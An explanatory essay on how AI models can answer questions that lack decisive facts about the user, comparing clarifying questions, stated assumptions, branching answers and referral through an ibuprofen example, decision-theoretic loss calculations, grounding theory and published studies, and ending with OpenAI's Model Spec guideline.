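# How AI Models Should Answer When Key Facts Are Missing: Questions, Stated Assumptions and Branching Answers

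## The problem of the missing fact and the possible responses

People often ask AI models questions that nobody could answer correctly from the words alone. One example is "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" For most adults the answer is yes, but for some people it is no or "ask a doctor first", and the question does not show which group the person belongs to. A decisive fact is a fact about the user or their situation that would change the right answer. An underspecified query is a question that leaves out at least one decisive fact.

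Official health sources name several decisive facts for this question. *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), states that most adults can use the drug but that it may be unsuitable for some people, including anyone who is pregnant, has a kidney condition, has problems with blood clotting or has ever had a stomach ulcer. MedlinePlus' *Ibuprofen*, a page from the US National Library of Medicine, lists backache among the drug's ordinary uses and tells readers to inform their doctor if they take anticoagulants ("blood thinners"). One reason for these warnings is stomach bleeding, which the US Food and Drug Administration's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* says is more likely in people who have had ulcers, take a blood thinner or are 60 or older. The label also tells people with kidney disease to ask a doctor before use.

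Pregnancy, blood thinners, kidney disease and a past ulcer are enough for a worked example, but the full list also includes asthma, heart disease and other medicines. The sources also differ on when to avoid ibuprofen in pregnancy. The NHS advises against it throughout unless a doctor or pharmacist recommends it, MedlinePlus warns specifically about use from around 20 weeks, and the FDA label stresses the last three months. The back pain itself may also be an emergency, which would matter far more than the choice of painkiller. The NHS's *Back pain* page sends people to an emergency department if they also have numbness in both legs or new trouble controlling the bladder or bowels.

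People tend to omit what seems obvious to them, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). A woman six months pregnant, for example, may not think to mention her pregnancy. Other users don't know that the fact matters, so phrasing the question more carefully would not help. Leaving things out does little harm between people. In *Who won the last elections?*, a master's thesis on underspecified questions, Huang (2025) points out that human speakers share a setting, a history and common knowledge, so leaving things unsaid saves effort. A pharmacist can see that a customer is pregnant. A language model usually has only the typed words and perhaps a rough location or some notes from earlier chats.

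Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, formally define when a question contains enough information to be answered. They treat a problem as a set of variables with constraints among them. Some values are given, and the model must find the value of a target variable. The target is known if every situation consistent with the given values leads to the same answer. If more than one answer remains possible, the problem is underspecified. A set of missing variables is sufficient if learning their values would always determine the answer, and the size of the smallest such set, *k*, measures how much is missing.

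To apply the definition to the ibuprofen question, suppose the four facts are yes-or-no variables, any yes means "check with a professional first", and four noes mean "go ahead". One yes is enough to determine the answer, but three noes are not, because the fourth fact can still reverse it, so *k* is 4. A model that asks only about blood thinners, gets a "no" and gives the all-clear has asked a sensible question but doesn't have enough information to justify its answer.

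### Six forms of reply

A model can answer such a question in several ways. The replies below use the NHS dose for 200 mg tablets and keep to the same four facts.

| Form | Reply to "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" |
|---|---|
| Silent default | "Yes. Take one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day." |
| Clarifying question | "Are you pregnant, do you take a blood thinner, or have you ever had a stomach ulcer or kidney disease?" |
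| Stated assumption | "I am assuming that you are not pregnant, take no blood thinner and have never had a stomach ulcer or kidney disease. In that case yes: one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day." |
| Branching answer | "If you are pregnant, avoid it unless a doctor or pharmacist advises it; paracetamol is usually the better choice. If you take a blood thinner, or have had a stomach ulcer or kidney disease, ask a doctor or pharmacist first. If none of this applies, yes: one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day." |
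| Referral | "Please ask a pharmacist or doctor whether ibuprofen is suitable for you." |
| Mixture | "For most adults, yes: one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day. Before you take any, are you pregnant or on a blood thinner, or have you ever had a stomach ulcer or kidney disease?" |

A silent default is an answer that assumes the most likely value for the missing fact without saying so. It is quick to read and right for most people who ask. When it is wrong, the user can catch the error only if they already know that the missing fact matters, and a user who knew that would probably have mentioned it. Some silent defaults are easy to spot. When Huang asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct "When did we become a unified country?", the model assumed that "we" meant the United States. A reader in Italy would notice this at once, but a reader with an old ulcer who asked about a dose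 would see an ordinary one that looks correct.

The model can ask a clarifying question to get the missing fact, either before it answers or as part of the answer. This works only if the user understands the question, knows the answer, is willing to give it, and comes back for the reply. Someone who takes apixaban daily without knowing it is a blood thinner will answer "no" in good faith when asked if they take one. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes and on how likely the user's answer is to change the advice.

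A stated assumption is an explicit statement of what the model took to be true in order to answer. It spares the user an extra turn, but the user has to read it, compare it with their own case, and, if it doesn't match, write back or disregard the advice. A user who skips straight to the advice, such as a drug dose, is no better off than if the model had made the assumption silently. The value of stating an assumption therefore depends on the correction rate, which is the share of users who notice and correct the assumption among those for whom it is false. If this rate is high, a stated assumption protects users nearly as well as a question and takes much less effort, but if it is low, the statement mostly protects whoever wrote it. Accepting an AI output that is wrong is called overreliance.

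In a branching answer, the model gives a different reply for each value of the missing fact. Users don't have to disclose anything, which may matter a lot when the missing fact is pregnancy, but they must read more and pick the branch that fits. Combinations of facts that call for the same advice can share a reply, so the branching answer in the table covers the sixteen combinations of four yes-or-no facts with three replies. A prompt in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) similarly instructs a model to list at most five interpretations of a question, each with its own answer, and the answers should differ meaningfully.

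Referral sends the user to a professional, who then has to gather the facts. This takes time and sometimes costs money, and the user may not go. Referral is the right response when users cannot supply the fact themselves. For example, people can have kidney disease without knowing it, and only a test would show it. But if the user could have answered four short questions in the chat, referral is a poor substitute for asking them.

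A model can also give a provisional answer and then ask one question, which lets most users act straight away. But if the question is about a dose, a user who stops reading after the dose gets a slightly hedged answer based on an assumption the model hasn't stated.

Researchers classify these forms differently, which affects what their results can show. In *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) survey three methods: rewriting the question behind the scenes, giving a long answer that covers every interpretation, and asking. They rate hidden rewriting, which is close to the silent default, as high-risk and invisible to the user. They rate asking as risk-free but disruptive, and place the long answer in between. These ratings are their own judgments rather than measurements, and the scheme leaves out stated assumptions.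 Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) include stated assumptions in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study of agents that search the web and write long reports. Their categories are Unaware, Assume and Ask, which roughly correspond to silent default, stated assumption and clarifying question, with no separate category for branching. They classify the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer, so "Assume" may include assumptions that a user reading only the answer would never see.

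### Why "it depends" is not enough

A model might also reply "It depends on your circumstances", or answer yes and add "this is not medical advice". Neither reply tells the reader which facts the answer depends on. "It depends" is true of every underspecified query, so the woman who is six months pregnant and the man with a pulled muscle get the same information, and neither can tell from it whether to avoid the tablets.

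The NHS page warns that "ibuprofen is not suitable for everyone" and then names the conditions. Without that list to check, a reader with an old ulcer would have no reason to think the warning applied to them. A stated assumption or a branching answer also has to name the facts so that the reader can check them. "Assuming you are in good health" is too vague, because many people with a healed ulcer consider themselves in good health.

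Criteria for judging AI answers do not always require the answer to say which fact is missing. The instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) call for an explicit expression of uncertainty, "ideally" one that points to its source. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on questions they should not simply answer, describes failure on an underspecified question as a single direct answer without any disclaimer or challenge. Success requires a request for clarification or a reply that covers several perspectives. A direct answer with a vague disclaimer fits neither description.

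### Ambiguity, ignorance and unanswerable questions

A missing fact about the user is easy to confuse with a word that has several meanings. Someone who asks "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" could mean a football team or a baseball team, so it is unclear which question they are asking. The ibuprofen question is clear, but the answer depends on facts about the person that are missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that missing facts are harder to detect because an ambiguous request contains the competing readings in its wording, whereas underspecification "leaves no such trace", and a model can fill in values it never asked about and still sound confident.

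*LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, makes nearly the same distinction but describes an underspecified request as one that cannot be solved without the missing information. That definition suits an agent that has to send a file to one particular address, but it is too strict for questions, because a branching answer can cover every possible user even if the model doesn't know who is asking.

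Researchers use the terms "ambiguity" and "underspecification" inconsistently. Tanjim and colleagues use "ambiguity" as the general term and treat missing context as one kind of it. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, instead treat ambiguous words as one kind of underspecification. A reported share of "ambiguous" or "underspecified" questions is therefore hard to interpret without the paper's definition.

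Gaps in a model's knowledge are a separate problem from missing facts about the user. A model may lack the maximum dose of ibuprofen, but that figure is on the leaflet and can be found by searching. No search of the public web will show whether this user is pregnant or has had an ulcer, and perfect medical knowledge would not reveal it either. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should separate uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that has to come from the user. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" covers only gaps in the model's knowledge.

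Some questions, such as "Will my back hurt on this day next year?", have no reliable answer however much the user discloses. An honest model would say so and perhaps add that back pain usually improves within a few weeks, as the NHS notes. Asking about blood thinners would be pointless. Tests such as *AbstentionBench* include both underspecified and unanswerable questions because a direct answer to either is a mistake. But the difference matters a lot to the user, since a model can answer an underspecified question once it has the missing facts.

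### Types of underspecification in language

Linguists have long studied sentences whose words do not fix their full meaning, and Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle use that work to sort underspecified questions into four types:

- A necessary component is missing. "What's the capital?" lacks a country. Huang cites a similar example from the linguist Robyn Carston, "Paracetamol is better", which leaves open what it is better than.
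- A word or reference is unclear, as with the Giants.
- The perspective or level of detail is unclear. A question about when the First World War broke out may concern the political or the military beginning.
- The standard or preference is unclear. "Recommend the best smartwatches" gives no measure of "best", and the possible measures are practically endless.

The ibuprofen question fits none of these well. Its grammar is complete, "I" means the person typing, and there is little doubt about what they want to know, apart from whether they mean tablets or gel. A closer match comes from CLAMBER, a collection of test questions that Huang describes, which has a category for requests with missing personal details, such as "Suggest me some gifts for my mother". That request is also clear, but the right answer depends on facts about the mother that the model doesn't have. A model can tell that "the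 Giants" needs explaining by paying close attention to the wording, but it has to know something about ibuprofen to see that the answer to a question about back pain depends on an old ulcer.

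## Theory: when asking is worth the cost

When a model notices that a fact is missing, decision theory can compare its possible replies by expected loss. This is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability. A clarifying question slightly inconveniences every user to save a few from a serious mistake. Whether to ask depends on how likely the mistake is, how much harm it would do, and how well a stated assumption or a branching answer would prevent it.

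### The expected loss of each reply

Suppose one fact is missing and has one likely value. Let *p* be the probability that this value is right for the user, and *L* the loss from a wrong answer. A silent default is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. A clarifying question takes some of the user's time and patience, a loss of *c*. If the user then gives the fact correctly, the advice is right and *c* is the only loss.

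A stated assumption takes every reader *s*, the effort of reading one more sentence. Users whom the assumption fits lose nothing more. Among the rest, a share *q* (the correction rate) notice the error and write back, which takes effort *k*. (In the previous section, *k* was the number of missing facts.) The others follow the wrong advice and lose *L*. For a branching answer, *r* is the effort of reading the branches and *b* is the chance that the user follows the right one.

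The numbers in the table are invented, and only their ratios matter. The default fits 80% of users (*p* = 0.8), and a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a question (*L* = 10, *c* = 1). Correcting an assumption takes as much effort as answering a question (*k* = 1), and reading takes little effort (*s* = 0.1, *r* = 0.3).

| Reply | Expected loss | With the invented numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent default | (1 − *p*)*L* | 2 |
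| Clarifying question | *c* | 1 |
| Stated assumption | *s* + (1 − *p*)[*qk* + (1 − *q*)*L*] | 0.48 if *q* = 0.9; 1.56 if *q* = 0.3 |
| Branching answer | *r* + (1 − *b*)*L* | 0.8 if *b* = 0.95; 1.3 if *b* = 0.9 |

At a correction rate of 0.9, the stated assumption loses less than half as much as the question, because four users in five only have to read one extra sentence. At 0.3, it loses 50% more than the question. The two break even near *q* = 0.61, so a developer who prefers stated assumptions under these numbers is relying on at least three in five users who get a false assumption to catch it. The stated assumption beats the silent default once *q* passes only about 0.06, because one sentence takes so little time to read.

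Branching breaks even with asking at *b* = 0.93. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.61 for *q*, because *q* covers only users for whom the assumption is false, while *b* covers everyone. If all the users whom the default fits find their branch, an overall rate of 0.93 requires only 65% of the others to find theirs. The formula also overstates the harm of some mistakes. It assigns the full loss *L* when a healthy user follows the pregnancy branch and takes paracetamol instead, which does little harm. A fuller model would assign a separate loss to each kind of mistake.

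Higher stakes favour asking. With *L* at 100, the silent default loses 20, the question still loses 1, and the stated assumption needs a correction rate of 0.96 to match the question. With *L* at 2, the silent default loses only 0.4, so the question is not worth asking. A question beats the silent default only while *p*, the chance that the default is right, is below 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 0.9 in the original example. If the default fits 99% of users, the silent default loses 0.1, and a stated assumption loses slightly more even if every affected user corrects it. An instruction to always ask, or to always state assumptions, will therefore be wrong for some questions.

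### The value of a question

The value of information is how much learning a fact before deciding is expected to improve the decision. Its upper limit is the expected value of perfect information. Linköping University's lecture notes *The value of information* equate this limit with the expected loss of the best action available now, because a decision maker with no uncertainty would lose nothing.

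A question can be worth no more than the loss from the best reply available without the missing fact. In the example, that reply may not be the silent default, which has a loss of 2. Suppose a needless trip to the pharmacist is also a loss of 2 for a healthy user. Sending everyone to the pharmacist then has a loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so no question can be worth more than 1.6. Asking a question that puts a burden of 1.8 on the user would be a mistake, even though 1.8 is less than the loss from the silent default.

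Most questions give imperfect information. A question's value is the present loss minus the expected loss after asking, which is found by taking the loss from the best reply to each possible answer and averaging these losses by the probability of each answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, restate a well-known proof that this value, before subtracting the cost of asking, cannot be negative if the same replies are available before and after the question. For any fixed reply, the average loss over all possible answers equals that reply's loss now, so any gain comes from switching to a different reply after some of the answers.

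Even an informative question is therefore worth nothing if its answer would not change the advice. Suppose the user has already said that they take apixaban, which is enough to settle the advice. Asking about ulcers would tell the model more about the user but leave the advice unchanged, so the user would incur *c* for no benefit.

Many systems instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected drop in uncertainty. This can pick the wrong question. If the pain is equally likely to have started at home or at work, asking where it started yields one bit of information, while asking about a blood thinner that 20% of users take yields only 0.72 bits. The question about where the pain started has the higher information gain, but its answer has no bearing on ibuprofen. The value of information is zero for that question and 1.6 for the one about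 the blood thinner. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their own method, in which the reward is certainty and asking carries no penalty.

Information gain works well when every remaining doubt affects the result. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) applies it to requests such as "Write a function to search for an item in a list", which leaves open whether the function should return the item's position or just true or false. The method has the model draft a sample of solutions that fit the request so far, draft several questions, and work out which answer to each question would fit each solution. It then asks the user the question that splits the solutions most evenly. If a yes-or-no question splits twenty solutions into two groups of ten, either answer rules out ten of them.

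They tested this on a guessing game with 15 animals and on 48 programming tasks from each of two benchmarks. In both, questions chosen this way led to better results than questions the model simply made up, although more capable models gained less. In the animal game, treating the sampled solutions as equally likely also worked better than using the model's own probabilities, which favoured some animals too strongly. These results support drafting possible answers before choosing a question, but they don't show whether to ask at all. The method treats "I don't know" as random noise and has no rule for when to stop asking.

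Kobalczyk and colleagues also point out that the most informative question would list every possible solution and have the user pick one. They reject this as unnatural and tiring, and the same objection applies to a branching answer with too many branches.

### Users who do not know, and several missing facts

The formula for asking assumes that every user knows the answer. Suppose instead that 30% reply "not sure", the model gives them the default answer, and that default fits them as often as it fits anyone else. The loss from asking is then 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6. If half of all users are unsure, asking is no better than the silent default. With 30% unsure, referring those users to a pharmacist lowers the loss from 1.6 to 1.48. Users who answer "no" without knowing that their medicine is a blood thinner are a harder problem, because the model can't detect the mistake from their reply.

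Ignorance also makes stating an assumption less useful, because users can't correct an assumption about a fact they don't know. If 30% of users are unsure, *q* cannot exceed 0.7. But asking also becomes less useful, so the break-even rate falls from 0.61 to about 0.28. When users often don't know a fact, the case for asking therefore weakens more than the case for stating an assumption.

The average loss from a silent default grows quickly as more facts are missing. If each of the four ibuprofen conditions is absent in 80% of users, independently of the others, only 41% of users have none of them, and the silent default loses 5.9 on average. Asking about each condition separately loses at most 4, and about 2.95 on average, because the model can stop at the first "yes".

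Valuing the questions one at a time can give a badly wrong result here. Suppose the model starts from the cautious reply, "check with a pharmacist first", and a needless trip counts as a loss of 2, as before. Even after three noes, the expected loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for referral and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the go-ahead, so the advice stays the same. The first question therefore has zero value by itself, and a model that looks only one question ahead never starts asking. But all four answers together are worth 0.82, so one message that asks about all four conditions is worth sending if the burden on the user is less than that.

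### From a calendar assistant to language models

Value-of-information theory dates from the 1960s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings from their e-mail. LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that a user reading a message wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

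Horvitz gave a utility to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not act, and the user wants the service or does not. Acting has the higher expected utility once the probability that the user wants the service passes some threshold. The program can also ask. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wants the service and better than acting if they don't, so it is the best choice in the middle range of probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct decision to act or hold back is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, while asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants the service and 0.7 if not. The program should then do nothing below a probability of 27%, ask between 27% and 78%, and act above 78%.

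These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so the threshold for opening one is higher. Horvitz also let users set the utilities. If LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

When LookOut guesses wrong, it opens a calendar window that the user did not want, and few people would overlook that. A false assumption in the second line of an answer about back pain is much easier to miss. Acting first and relying on the user to correct mistakes is therefore safer for a calendar program than for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

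Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, compare search assistants that ask questions before showing results with ones that ask afterwards. In their models, the right amount of feedback to request depends on how much it improves the search and how much effort it takes to give. They leave measuring these values to later work.

Language models make such calculations possible in ordinary conversation. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability of each thing a user might want, simulate replies to each available question, and ask only if the expected gain exceeded a fixed penalty per question. One test combined guessing an animal, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, where it earned 10. With the same penalty per question, the method kept asking for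 longer about the disease. A rule that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence cannot make this distinction, because confidence does not measure how serious a mistake would be.

The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it was weaker when questions had a high cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in the combined game, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05 per question but trailed by 0.90 points at a cost of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing scored 0. The models' probability estimates were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, which is worrying for medical use. Dong and colleagues assumed the cost of a question rather than measuring it in people.

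Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add the option on which stated assumptions depend, namely that a user may correct an answer afterwards. Their method, REVOIR, needs no extra training. In its question-answering version it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become weights.
2. The model drafts five questions. For each one it simulates the user's reply under every hypothesis, updates the weights, drafts an answer and scores that answer.
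3. The model also scores the answer it could give immediately. If the user is able to reply, it adds the expected gain from a correction, minus the cost of writing one.
4. It asks the best question if that question, after subtracting the costs of reading and replying, scores higher than answering now.

A message carries no penalty up to a word budget, such as 100 words for the model and 50 for the user. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily with length.

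The main test used ambiguous factual questions from a collection of 2,000, with a second language model simulating the user and another scoring the answers from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answering directly scored 0.495. REVOIR scored 0.537 with about two questions per conversation, and its best score was 0.553, with 5.6 questions. A version that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540. These differences are modest, but the possible range was also narrow, since a model that was given the correct answer and only rephrased it scored 0.619. A brute-force method that sampled 20 responses, took a majority vote on whether to ask and kept the best one scored 0.564, but used more than three times as much computation as REVOIR's most compute-intensive setting.

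REVOIR did better on household cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. Extra reasoning alone did not have this effect. On the factual questions, an ordinary prompted GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low.

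When the simulated user could correct its answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections and asked fewer questions. At the largest word budget, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, and the user made 1.3 corrections. At the smallest budget, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but the user made 1.25 corrections, which was more than the number of questions avoided.

This preference for correction depends heavily on *q*. REVOIR sets the probability of a correction equal to its estimated probability that the leading hypothesis is wrong, which amounts to assuming that almost every user who gets a wrong answer will object. The simulated user also has access to the exact intended meaning and compares every answer with it. If *q* is 1, the stated assumption in the worked example loses only 0.3, compared with 1 for a question, so it is unsurprising that answering first does well.

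A small check with people gives some reason for doubt, because it shows that they can let a wrong interpretation pass even with the right one in front of them. Nine members of a university read transcripts alongside a note of what the user had meant, and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied the user. The simulated user had rejected 18 of the answers, and the human readers rejected only 8 of those. Six of the answers that only the simulated user rejected looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. The simulated user also made errors, accepting seven answers that the readers rejected. The readers were judging other people's conversations, so the result does not measure *q*.

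REVOIR was more robust to unsure users. In the setting without corrections, it still gave the most correct answers of the methods compared when the simulated user responded to a fifth of its questions with non-answers such as "I don't remember exactly". A user who is confident but wrong would be a harder test.

In the same experiment, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, direct answers unexpectedly beat all the methods that asked questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that this was because the model branched, listing several interpretations at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, it named five actors from five different productions. The scoring rules did not penalise length and the judge already knew which interpretation was right, so in the formula *r* was 0 and *b* was close to 1. These values make branching look as if it has almost no downside, but a person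 has to read the list and may pick the wrong film.

### Grounding: how people check that they understand each other

Psychologists have studied the same choice in human conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define grounding as the process by which people reach the shared belief that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. In each contribution, one person presents something and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, he has not succeeded in asking his question until she is ready to answer it.

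People look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a relevant reply or continued attention, and do not simply take silence as agreement. They look for more evidence when details matter. For example, customers phoning British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise their combined effort, a principle they call least collaborative effort. Saying something incomplete and letting the other person help often takes less work overall than composing a perfect request. On this view, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" is an ordinary way to open a conversation, and a follow-up question is a normal part of it.

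Typing takes more effort than speaking, and changing speakers is harder in writing, so people try to do more in each turn. In a chat window, this favours stated assumptions and branching answers. But people prefer to repair their own mistakes, because a repair by someone else usually takes extra turns. When a stated assumption is wrong, the user has to repair the model's mistake, and the theory gives some reason to expect that users often won't bother.

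Davies (2006) found stronger support in recorded dialogue for the principle of least individual effort than for that of least collaborative effort. If users behave this way with chatbots, they will leave out details that are tedious to type, and some will skip a correction even when it would save trouble later.

Grounding theory and the cost model differ most clearly when the user doesn't respond to a stated assumption. Under the cost model, stating the assumption can still be the best reply, provided that *q* is high. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the AI model has presented the assumption but the user has not yet accepted it. A user who reads the dose and closes the window may have checked all the conditions or none of them. Even "thanks" may refer only to the dose. This uncertainty is a reason to ask for an explicit answer when a mistake would be serious.

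The two also count effort differently. In a conversation between people, both people's effort matters. A language model can draft twenty questions and discard nineteen with little effort, so almost all the effort that matters is the user's. The cost model also includes harm, while grounding concerns only understanding. A user and a model can agree that the user takes no blood thinner and both be wrong. Clark and Brennan add that misunderstandings tend to grow if nobody repairs them quickly. The formula counts *L* only once, which is too little if the user asks five more questions that rest on the same false assumption.

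*Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) describes a spoken system for front-desk requests at Microsoft that combined the two approaches. When a visitor's request was unclear, the system compared the cost of asking now with the expected cost of going back later. It could confirm the most likely request, ask the visitor to repeat it, or ask about one informative word, such as "shuttle". It also adjusted the costs as questions and repairs accumulated. The worked example leaves out this adjustment by keeping *c* fixed, although a third question in a row probably annoys people more than the first.

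### Quantities to measure

Developers can estimate *p* from data about the people who ask a given question, who may differ from the general population. Estimating the loss *L* requires a judgement about harm, which in the case of ibuprofen should come from doctors. Reading effort is easier to measure and matters less, since doubling *s* to 0.2 raises the break-even correction rate only from 0.61 to 0.67.

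The cost of a question, *c*, matters much more. If *c* is 0.5 instead of 1, a stated assumption needs a correction rate of 0.89 to match asking, and if *c* is 1.5 it needs only 0.33. Measuring *c* means counting the users who abandon the conversation as well as the seconds spent typing, because a user who leaves without an answer may lose far more than the effort of replying.

Researchers can measure *q* only among users for whom the assumption is false. In a study of 100 people in which the assumption fits 80, only the other 20 provide evidence about correction. The study also has to record what people do, since someone may notice a false assumption and follow the advice anyway. To measure *b*, researchers need to see which branch people follow. Small errors in *b* matter more, since a fall of ten percentage points adds 1.0 to the expected loss in the example, compared with 0.18 for the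 same fall in *q*.

Simulated users are a poor way to estimate either rate, because their instructions largely determine whether they read carefully and object. Later sections cover the experiments in which real people had to correct an assumption or choose a branch.

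## Deployed assistants: what users omit and what developers instruct

Collections of real questions show what people leave out when nobody has told them what to include. Researchers built most of these collections to test models, so the questions are only a rough guide to how people write to an assistant.

### How often questions lack something

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 factual questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and added all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. They then used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to label each question as fully specified or underspecified. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified, with the other two sets in between.

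These percentages are rough. The labelling model agreed with existing labels on 71% of 855 test questions, and with a linguist's labels on 77% of another 150. Errors at that rate could alone produce a share as large as TriviaQA's. The model also flagged some questions that weren't missing anything a user could supply. One asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer is Franz Liszt, and the model flagged the question because accounts of his father's illness conflict. Another asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", but those are two pieces by different composers, so the user needs a correction rather than a clarifying question.

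Missing details seem to cause errors. Huang and colleagues had one model add the missing details to the underspecified questions and another answer the rewritten versions. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's score for matching the expected answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. On TriviaQA, whose quiz questions usually contain enough information, GPT-4o gained 7.8 points and Gemini lost 1.6. The rewriting model could see the expected answers, so the researchers treat the gains as an upper bound.

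In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) used material closer to everyday requests. They kept 653 of 86,052 questions that people had posted with pictures on nine Korean websites. One person had taken down a ceiling hook and asked how to remove "this". Another asked whether there were more baby dragons than the three in the picture, without naming the game.

GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to spell out what the asker had left implicit, and three people checked the rewrites. A second model graded answers to both versions against a short checklist. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewritten ones, while GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, went from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search on the original questions raised GPT-5's score by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points from rewriting. A question about dragons from a game, for example, is hard to search for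 if it doesn't name the game.

The 653 questions cannot be used to estimate how common such omissions are, because they were heavily filtered. Choi and colleagues removed questions that three older models could answer well, which eliminated 88% of those left at that stage, and human checkers later discarded questions they found unclear. The missing information was also often visible in the picture. For example, the rewritten question about the hook describes a metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hanger, which the asker had already photographed. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from the rewriting model recognising an object or a game that the tested model had not. Only 21 of the questions concern health.

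### What a conversation log cannot show

Neither study shows how often people omit a fact such as an old ulcer. Logs of conversations with an assistant would not show it either, because a pregnant woman and a man with a pulled muscle who type the same question about ibuprofen leave identical records. A researcher can list the facts that might have mattered but cannot tell which of them were true of the person who asked. The omissions that researchers can count, such as an unnamed game, are mostly those that are evident from the wording or the picture, which are also the easiest for a model to notice.

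The correction rate has the same problem. Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 people that it is assuming they take no blood thinner, and 30 write back to say that they do. If 40 of the 1,000 take one, the correction rate is 75% and ten people are left with advice based on a false assumption. If 200 take one, the rate is 15% and 170 are left with such advice. The log is the same in both cases because it records the corrections but not how many people should have made one. To estimate that number, a developer would need separate data, for example from asking a sample of users afterwards which medicines they take.

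### OpenAI's guideline

Developers therefore have to write instructions without knowing how often their models' assumptions are false. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes a guideline titled "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI uses "guideline" to mean a weak default that context can override even without an explicit instruction.

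In conversation, the model may combine any of four responses:

- ask for details, either immediately or after gathering information and sketching possible plans;
- state its assumptions, ask the user to confirm them, or both;
- answer on an informed guess, or take a cautious action that limits unwanted and irreversible results;
- suggest how more information would improve the answer.

The list has separate options for guessing and for stating an assumption, so a model could assume a default without telling the user. It has no entry for a branching answer, although one of OpenAI's examples allows a "comprehensive answer" instead of a question.

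OpenAI also says the model should first try to fill the gap from the conversation or from trusted sources such as files and web pages, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. It should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Usually it should attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear. Trivial questions, in OpenAI's words, "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct".

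This is close to the comparison of expected losses in the previous section. OpenAI names the loss from a mistake, *L*, and the burden of a question, *c*, but leaves *p* mostly implicit and gives the model no guidance on the correction rate, *q*.

The examples show how OpenAI applies the rule:

| Request | Reply OpenAI wants | Reply OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Colleges in Rochester, New York, with an offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester | A question about whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
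| The roster of "the giants" | A question naming three teams, or the San Francisco roster if the model's memory shows that the user is a fan | The San Francisco roster without any such evidence |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Questions about the tone and about shared memories | A finished but generic card |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | A request for the name of the medicine | A refusal, or a guess that it is ibuprofen |
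| Python code to translate into JavaScript, for a developer who wants only code | Code with a comment noting that it is for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser | A question about where the code will run |

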